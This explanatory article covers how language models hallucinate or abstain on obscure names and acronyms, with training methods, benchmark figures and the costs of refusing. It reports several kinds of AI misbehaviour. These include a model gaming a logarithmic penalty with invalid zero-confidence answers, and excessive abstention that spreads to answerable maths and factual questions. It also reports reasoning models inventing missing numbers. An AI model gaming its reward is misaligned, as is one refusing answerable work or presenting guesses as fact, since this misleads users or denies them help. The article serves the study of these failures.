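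Farquhar and colleagues tested a less direct form of self-assessment. They showed a model several of its own answers, asked whether the main one was true, and scored that answer by the probability the model gave to "true". This method had an average AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. In a separate test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They conclude that models are better at detecting gaps in their knowledge than people had thought, but don't know that they have this ability.

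Kim and colleagues found that a model's stated uncertainty was the best signal for answers in which it already expressed doubt, but not for confident errors. An invented expansion given without a caveat, such as "Multi-Client Persistence", is a confident error. Asking the model "Are you sure?" may produce useful doubt, but a reply of "95%" is weak evidence that the expansion is real. Cheang and colleagues didn't test stated confidence, so it is unclear whether stated confidence works any better than activations on associated errors.

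### Consistency from day to day

A user can also ask the same question again on another day. For ten weeks, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It assessed the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The report describes clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

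Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* doesn't measure calibration, although its subtitle says that chatbots have "a confidence problem". None of its five criteria compares a chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right. One criterion, consistency, means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. Another, transparency, includes communicating uncertainty. The study also has no access to the chatbots' internal signals. It can therefore show that a chatbot contradicts itself without a warning, but not whether a better-calibrated one would have warned the user.

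The questions also differ from those about obscure acronyms. They range from simple facts to public issues that people have written plenty about, such as voter ID and asylum support. Because there are only 22 questions, the results can't give a reliable error rate for other subjects.

A chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next because the company updated it or a web search found a new page, so a change doesn't necessarily show that the model was uncertain. In an earlier trial, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing the charity's fact checks. Asking each question ten times on the same day, with search turned off, would help separate uncertainty in the model from changes in its sources.

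A user can apply the same idea to an acronym by asking about it in several new conversations. If the expansion changes, either the acronym has several meanings or at least some of the answers are wrong. If it stays the same, the model may have learned the correct expansion, or it may be repeating a mistake.

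## Training a model to say it does not know

People using a chat assistant rarely see the internal signals that predict a wrong answer, and few will ask the same question ten times. Developers have therefore tried to train models to show uncertainty in the answer itself. Some train for calibration, so that the model's stated confidence is accurate, and others for abstention, so that the model withholds answers that are probably wrong.

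A model can learn to state its confidence accurately without learning to say "I don't know", or the reverse. Suppose two models are each asked to expand 100 acronyms. Both have partly learned 60 of them, of which they get 45 right, and have not learned the other 40. The first model gives an expansion for all 100, stating 75% confidence for the 60 and 1% for the 40. Its confidence is accurate, but 55 of its expansions are false. The second model replies "I don't know" to the 40 and answers the 60 with 100% confidence, but a quarter of those answers are wrong.

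Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a real example of the first kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, which went to Annick Bricaud. A model they had trained for calibration answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and a note that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography. A version trained only to get answers right answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The 25% is a useful warning, but someone could still copy the false name without it.

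The same paper includes a model rewarded for abstaining. When told to answer every question and state its confidence, this model had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained for calibration. Calibration error is computed by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between the confidence and the share of right answers in each group.

An accurate confidence estimate is more flexible than a plain "I don't know", because a developer can make the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a chosen threshold, but can't recover a probability from "I don't know".

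### Relabelling what a model doesn't know

Teaching a model missing facts through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce written example answers, can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

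*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a fine-tuned model responds to an unfamiliar question by imitating the answers that went with unfamiliar questions in training, according to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). The 2025 paper also describes later evidence that the words of newly taught answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. So a company that fine-tunes a model on its glossary of internal acronyms may also teach it to give a confident expansion for any unfamiliar acronym.

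The imitation can also work in the developer's favour. If the unfamiliar training questions have "I don't know" as their answer, the model should give that reply to other unfamiliar questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, describe one version of the method:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with some randomness in its answers.
2. Mark the question as unknown if none of the 256 answers is right.
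3. Replace the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", and keep the correct answer for the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the whole set.

Wei and colleagues call this R-Tuning, after *R-Tuning* (2023), an early study of models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The study's main method was closer to calibration, because it kept the correct answers and taught the model to add whether it was certain. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaced the answers to unknown questions with refusals. Models trained with this variant refused a very high share of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused few.

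The method's weak point is how it separates known from unknown. A model that guesses evenly among 1,250 plausible expansions has nearly a one-in-five chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The method would then treat the acronym as known and train the model to give its expansion, which is the kind of example Gekhman and colleagues warn about. A stricter rule would relabel as unknown more questions that the model usually gets right, teaching it to withhold facts it knows.

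*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes excessive abstention and continued hallucination as known risks of training a model to say it does not know. It tries to reduce them by building the training set from the model's internal states as well as its answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) weights each training example by how well the model knows the fact, rather than sorting facts into known and unknown.

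### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require labels for which questions the model can answer correctly.

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1 after each answer. They then took the usual reward for right answers and subtracted a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome:

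R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which subtracts nothing when q equals p and a positive amount otherwise. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If an expansion has a 25% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.0625 for stating 25%, 0 for stating 0%, and −0.5 for stating 100%.

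When the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty that encourages honest confidence also encourages the best answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right loses about 0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated and never right. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty didn't fall into this pattern.

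The Brier reward doesn't teach abstention. A model that gives its best guess and honestly states its confidence p has an expected reward of p², which is never below the zero it would get for an empty answer with zero confidence. Even a blind guess among 1,250 expansions, given with near-zero confidence, would have a slightly higher expected reward than an empty answer.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, in which the team had left both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

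| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

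The results on obscure facts are much weaker. On SimpleQA, the Brier-trained model was right 12.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, far better than the ordinarily trained model's 0.88. But if most of that 0.34 error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still nearly 50%. Its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. On better-known trivia, the calibration error was 0.06 and the ranking was right 73% of the time. The training mostly taught the model to judge whether the supplied paragraphs held the answer, which may explain why it helped less when the model had to judge its own memory.

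### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues reward abstention directly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

The training method has the model answer the same question several times, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a model asked about an acronym gives two false expansions and abstains twice. Under a two-way reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all four responses get −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, abstaining gets 0, so the average is −0.5. The abstentions are above that average and the false expansions are below it, so the model learns to abstain.

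An abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The reward therefore sets a confidence threshold of about 50%, by the same rule that applies to benchmark scores. He and colleagues point out that with such fixed penalties, a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the results when the models were given no documents and had to rely on the knowledge stored in their parameters. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

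| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

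Fine-tuning on the correct answers stopped both models from abstaining and made them less accurate, as the 2024 work on unfamiliar facts would predict. The two-way reward produced the most right answers, but also far more wrong ones than the three-way reward.

R-Tuning and the three-way reward made Llama abstain about equally often, but on different questions. Before this training, about 38% of the answers Llama gave were right. After R-Tuning, 37% were right, so the model was abstaining almost as readily on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't. With the three-way reward, 60% were right. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen, raising the share of given answers that were right from 27% to 46%, but the share was higher with the three-way reward, at 59%.

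Wei and colleagues suggest that labels made before training go out of date as the model learns. The three-way reward adjusts because it depends on the model's current answers. When the team added their labels of unknown questions to this reward, the average results got slightly worse.

The size of the reward for abstaining matters less than one might expect. On CRAG with documents supplied, raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention from 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%. Lowering it from 0 to −0.5 reduced abstention to 15.4% and increased wrong answers to 26.9%.

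The way answers are marked can greatly affect how often a model abstains. The team normally used a language model to mark answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A rigid program rejects right answers in unexpected wording, so the model does better by abstaining. Acronym expansions would need similar care, since a strict string comparison might reject a correct expansion over a hyphen or a plural.

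Several methods from 2026 refine these rewards. *TIAR* adapts to the difficulty of each question, so developers don't have to set the risk by hand. *KARL* tries to track the limits of the model's knowledge without elaborate labelled data. *Abstain-R1* also rewards a model for explaining what information is missing. For an acronym, asking which product or field the user means would be more helpful than just saying "I don't know".

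### When reasoning training weakens abstention

Most reinforcement learning on language models aims instead to improve their reasoning. It usually rewards only right answers, and several studies have found that it makes models less likely to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 sets of questions. These include more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, because they have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, leave out necessary details or concern recent events. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

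To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had made their answers more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary number, they often made one up.

The Tülu 3 models show where in post-training this happens, because their developers released a version from each stage. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences increased abstention for most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it. For questions with missing context, however, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage.

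More time to reason didn't help much either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma between detecting a fake name and declining to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both kinds of model, which also suggests that part of the problem is how models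 act on their uncertainty.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. On mathematics problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training, although none had declined very often before it.

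The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, made mostly by removing a condition or making it vague, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unsolvable problems in the same test, but its accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to 7 percentage points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still declined only 4%, though it learned to abstain when 30% of the training problems were unsolvable.

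This fix doesn't teach a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. On solvable problems, "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess never scored lower, even when the problem was far too hard for the model. An acronym with a real expansion is like a solvable problem, so the same reward applied to acronyms would discourage invention only for those that have no expansion.

The two-way reward in the study by Wei and colleagues nearly eliminated abstention on questions that the models had to answer from memory. This is better evidence about facts, and it shows that the effect isn't limited to impossible mathematics. The three-way reward increased abstention with the same learning method, so the two-way reward caused the drop, not reinforcement learning itself. Reasoning models can also differ widely in how often they abstain, as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini did on SimpleQA.

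Restoring some abstention may take little training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models for ten steps on a single unanswerable problem, which was enough to change when they abstained. The training probably brings out an ability the models already have, since one problem can hardly teach a model to recognise missing information in general. If so, it may also make the models abstain more readily on questions they can answer.

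### Does abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

No developer can write training examples for every obscure acronym, so this kind of training is useful for technical names only if it carries over to names and fields outside the training set.

Learning to say "I don't know" carries over fairly well from one set of short factual questions to another. Wei and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen only on CRAG, yet both models also gave fewer wrong answers on the other three sets. Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, from 53.9% to 18.9% and, on the hardest set, from 64.7% to 16.0%, while its accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 points on any set. Qwen's wrong answers fell even further, from 60.1% to 25.0%, from 60.7% to 12.7% and from 76.7% to 5.3%, though its accuracy fell by up to 4.3 points. These results come closest to a test on rare acronyms, because the questions have real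 answers that the model may or may not have learned.

Excessive abstention can also carry over to other tasks. Wei and colleagues gave the CRAG-trained Llama models grade-school mathematics problems. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved by the original model. The version trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG answers also lowered the share solved, to 16.3%. Training on short answers therefore seems to have damaged the model's arithmetic, and many of the R-Tuning version's abstentions may have been justified. A developer who tested only factual questions would have missed this damage.

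The benchmark paper *DeclineCraft* (October 2026) tested abstention-trained models on questions with supporting documents. Trust-Align, a 7-billion-weight model, correctly abstained on 89.7% of the questions that called for it, up from 57.0% before its abstention training. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every model other than these two versions attempted at least 78.7%. The paper concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining but does not improve the trade-off.

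That conclusion is too broad to cover all abstention training, because the three-way reward made Llama more accurate on the questions it answered. The test also put Trust-Align, which had been trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, at a disadvantage, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. This mismatch shows that a model can learn a rule that works in training, such as "answer only from the page", and apply it where it no longer fits.

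A model's ability to tell which questions are risky may also transfer to new questions even when its threshold for abstaining does not. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe on one set of reasoning questions to choose an answer or "cannot answer", then tested it on a different set. The probe's abstention score still separated answerable from unanswerable questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its decisions were worse than those the model made when offered "cannot answer" as an option, partly because the probe's threshold didn't suit the new questions. The study covered evidence missing from the prompt rather than facts missing from the model's memory. If the same holds for acronyms, a developer could fix much of the problem by adjusting the threshold on a modest set of questions from the relevant field.

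Many transfer tests use questions that nobody can answer, which are a poor substitute for questions about obscure facts. Shi and colleagues report that training on unsolvable mathematics raised one model's abstention from 1% to 94% on SelfAware, a set of questions such as where all aliens are located. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* found that, also on SelfAware, 87.5% of its model's "I don't know" replies were appropriate, compared with 74.7% for R-Tuning. The wording of a question about aliens shows that nobody has the answer, whereas a model asked "What does PGGB stand for?" has to rely on its memory of the name to judge whether it has learned the expansion.

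A test with invented names, such as PhantomBench, would be better, but none of the training studies by Wei, Damani, Shi and their colleagues included one. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstain more on invented names also tend to abstain more on existing ones, so training could improve a model's score on invented names just by making it more cautious about every name. A fair test would put invented, rare and common names from the same field in one set and compare the trained model with the original on each type.

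Long answers are also a problem because these rewards give the whole response a single score. Suppose someone asks how MCP works with Supabase, and the model has accurate information about Supabase but doesn't know what MCP stands for. It should explain what it can and leave out the expansion, rather than invent one or answer only "I don't know". If it does invent one, a low score also penalises the true sentences, while a high score may reward the invention. Scoring each claim separately would address this, perhaps using detectors like those Obeso and colleagues built for individual names. But those detectors also flag some real names, so a model trained against them would learn to omit obscure but correct terms that specialists need.

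## What refusing to answer costs

A model that leaves out every term it is unsure of makes fewer false claims, but it also withholds facts it has learned. Three quantities describe this trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Error among answers given is the share of those answers that are wrong. Wrongful abstention means declining a question the model would have answered correctly.

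A tester can count the first two from a model's ordinary output. Measuring wrongful abstention is harder, because the tester has to make the model answer the questions it declined. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough estimate. When prompted to guess, the model got 5.8 more questions right per 100 and 55.9 more wrong. So by abstaining, it had lost about a quarter of the right answers it could have given, and had avoided almost ten wrong answers for each right one lost.

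### How AA-Omniscience scores an abstention

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much better, so a model can't calculate how confident it should be before answering.

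A second model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the reported figures are:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is different from how often its answers are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% at launch, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. More than half of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, not counting partial ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49%, yet slightly more than half of its answers were right.

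The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 10 wrong but abstains on only 20, so the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

A model that always abstains has a net score of 0, because it gets nothing right and nothing wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its net score was about -10 because its hallucination rate was 81%.

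Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the score, though no model came close to exploiting it. The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them, and the next attempted 65%. They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. On the launch figures, that would give GPT-5 about 14 points and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, so both would beat the program that never answers, which would place fourth under the current penalty. A model would also need to be only 33% confident, rather than 50%, before answering improved its expected score.

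### Two models with nearly the same score

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that two models can behave very differently and still get nearly the same net score. In September 2026, on the original version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Their net scores were 42 and 43, respectively.

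These figures imply roughly the following results per 100 questions. The last column includes partial answers, which the comparison doesn't list separately.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

About 13% of Argon's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of Astra's. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon, but also about 11 more wrong ones.

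Which model is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, the two tie when:

50 − 7.5k = 63 − 18.9k

The solution is k ≈ 1.1, so Argon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the credit for a right one. The benchmark sets k at 1, close to the break-even point, which is why the net scores almost tie. At k = 0.5, Astra leads by about 54 to 46. At k = 2, Argon leads by 35 to 25. Above about 3.3, Astra scores worse than a program that never answers, and above about 6.7 so does Argon.

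This calculation assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. Both models might abstain more if the prompt stated a high penalty, as the four frontier models did on SimpleQA.

The comparison also can't show how many right answers Argon loses by being cautious. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than an older Google model's, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have learned fewer of these facts, or it may have learned them and declined to give them. Telling Argon to guess would help separate the two explanations, as it did for GPT-5-mini.

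### The current version

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower than before, though they haven't become worse. The new results aren't comparable with older ones, including the September figures for Argon and Astra.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

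Fable, the most accurate model, again guesses more often than Carbon, which has the best net score. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which would be a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would have the higher net score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

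Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall ranking of models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that always abstained would therefore get a third of the credit available for AA-Omniscience, though a different choice of weights would change that share.

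### Does caution spread to real things?

Jung and Gonen tested whether models scored well on PhantomBench only because they were generally reluctant to answer, by comparing how often they declined to answer about its invented names and about common real ones. Many models declined far more often on the invented names, so their caution was at least partly selective. But the three that declined most often on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more often than other models on common ones, so some of their good results probably came from general reluctance.

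Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable programming requests. About 95% of the responses were correct, and the rest were hallucinations.

The models that handled impossible requests well did not do worse on solvable ones. Models that fabricated more on the impossible requests also tended to fabricate more on the solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of the impossible requests, the third-lowest rate, and did not refuse or hallucinate on any of the 91 solvable ones.

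These findings conflict less than they seem to. PhantomBench measures a model's tendency to decline to answer, but Jung and Gonen didn't check whether the model could have answered. Declining can also be the right response to a question about a common name, since some abstract concepts have no date or place of origin. The study therefore shows that caution can spread to real names, but not how many correct answers users lose.

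In the code benchmark, every solvable request has a known solution, so refusing one is clearly a mistake. However, the models refused only 31% of the impossible requests, so few wrongful refusals would be expected. The solvable requests also replaced invented packages with real ones that do the same job, and the models' training data probably included plenty of text about most of those. A model trained to abstain far more often could refuse more of the solvable requests. In *DeclineCraft*, Trust-Align attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions.

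The missing test would use real but obscure names, where a model may or may not have learned the answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came closer with 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others, worded the same way, were about real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess at answers about the obscure ones.

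Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, so a model has a small chance of answering correctly and therefore an incentive to guess. This is unhelpful for users. A model loses no right answers by declining to describe an invented paper. A guess about an obscure real paper may be right, but it is also harder to recognise as a guess.

People can make the opposite mistake and dismiss something real because it seems odd. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes how a small company's news filter picked up Anthropic's announcement of a hardware standard for AI agents. The company's triage flagged it as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about quantum lasers sounded made up. Opening the web page showed that the announcement was real. Churchill argues that whether something looks invented to a model depends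 on what the model has seen before, not on whether the thing exists. This is one anecdote, but new technical names are especially likely to be dismissed this way because they are always unfamiliar at first.

### Who benefits from a guess?

A wrong guess costs little if the user can check it. Suppose an engineer needs to know what PGGB stands for. Finding out without help takes 20 minutes, but checking a suggested expansion takes one. If the suggestion has probability p of being right, the average time saved is:

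19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1 minutes

The engineer gains from any suggestion with more than a 5% chance of being right. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 50% confident would withhold many suggestions the engineer could use. A blind guess among 1,250 expansions wouldn't help, though, because its chance of being right is far below 5%.

A patient who finds an abbreviation in a medical letter may have no way to check a model's expansion of it. If acting on a false expansion does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the patient gains only from answers with more than a 98% chance of being right. A suggestion with a 25% chance of being right would help the engineer but endanger the patient, even though both could type exactly the same question.

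A chat assistant often can't tell whether a user is able to judge its answer. People who ask about an obscure name usually can't, which favours abstaining over an unmarked guess. A clearly labelled guess could suit both kinds of user, but only if people take the label into account.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They relied less on its wrong answers, but still relied on them to some extent. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

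A brief "I'm not certain" may do little good at the top of a long, detailed description of Multi-Client Persistence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people tended to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Wording that matched the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the answers were and how accurate they actually were.

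### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranked the possible outcomes in its 2025 version. From best to worst, they are:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Ordinary accuracy scoring treats the last three as equal, so it gives developers no credit for following the lower half of this ranking.

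A hedged guess is better than no answer if it is right and worse if it is wrong. Whether an unsure model should guess therefore depends on how likely it is to be right and how large the gaps between the outcomes are, but the ranking gives only their order. The gap between no answer and a hedged wrong answer is one minute for the engineer looking up PGGB, but it could be much larger for the patient.

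Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) also leaves this to judgement. Claude is meant to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. But the constitution treats needless caution and unhelpful answers as real drawbacks, so abstaining is not a safe default.

Models don't always follow these documents. In the September test, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it didn't get right. The benchmark's published prompt may have contributed, because it tells models to give only the answer, with no explanation. That leaves little room for a hedged guess, which the Model Spec ranks above not answering if the guess is right and below it if the guess is wrong.

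### Between guessing and refusing

A labelled guess keeps a useful lead without presenting it as a fact, but AA-Omniscience gives no credit for one. In an example from its grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. A model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader has to mark the reply as not attempted. A wrong guess with the same wording would get the same mark. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model's labelled guesses are any good, and a developer who wants a higher score has no reason to improve them.

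A label also has to change what the model does next. In the code benchmark, models sometimes warned about a problem and then wrote the ungrounded code anyway. Such answers made up 4% of hallucinations for the two oldest models and 29% for the three that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues read this as a stage of learning in which a model notices the problem before it learns to act on it. The warning may help a careful reader, but it doesn't change what the installation command does. A model that labels its expansion of an acronym as a guess should not go on to describe features.

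A partial answer, which gives the facts the model has and leaves out the one it lacks, can be much more useful than a bare refusal. One request in the code benchmark is for a nonexistent Rust package called serde_ultra. In the ideal response, the model points out that the package doesn't exist and then completes the task with serde, a real package. Refusals in that benchmark were rarely short, with a median length of 2,953 characters, compared with 2,239 for confident fabrications.

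Some answers in PhantomBench declined the question but still included false statements about related subjects, so anything a model adds when it declines to answer needs the same care as any other claim. A model that says it doesn't recognise an acronym and then lists similar ones can still invent one of them.

A clarifying question works best when the model has learned several meanings of an acronym and the context doesn't favour one. Someone who asks about DX can say whether they repair air conditioners or write software, and in either case the model can then give a real expansion. The user only has to send one more message.

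Asking the user for context helps less when the model has learned no meaning for the acronym. If the user says they saw MCP in a database manual, the model could use that detail to invent a more plausible expansion. It would still need to decline if the context didn't help it recall an expansion.

A model should also ask before it offers an expansion, because early errors can persist. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again in later turns. The share of hallucinated claims generally rose over a conversation for legal questions but fell for coding, probably because the later coding questions were narrower.

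### Looking the name up

A model loses much less by declining to answer from memory when it can search instead, so it can decline more often. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. If a search gives the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and the delay loses 0.1 points, searching earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average. Answering from memory with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1, which is better than searching only when p is above 85%. Without search, answering from memory would be better than abstaining whenever p is above 50%.

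A model that doesn't know much can still be useful if it recognises when it doesn't know something. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have low accuracy but also a low hallucination rate, may suit systems that pass hard questions to outside tools.

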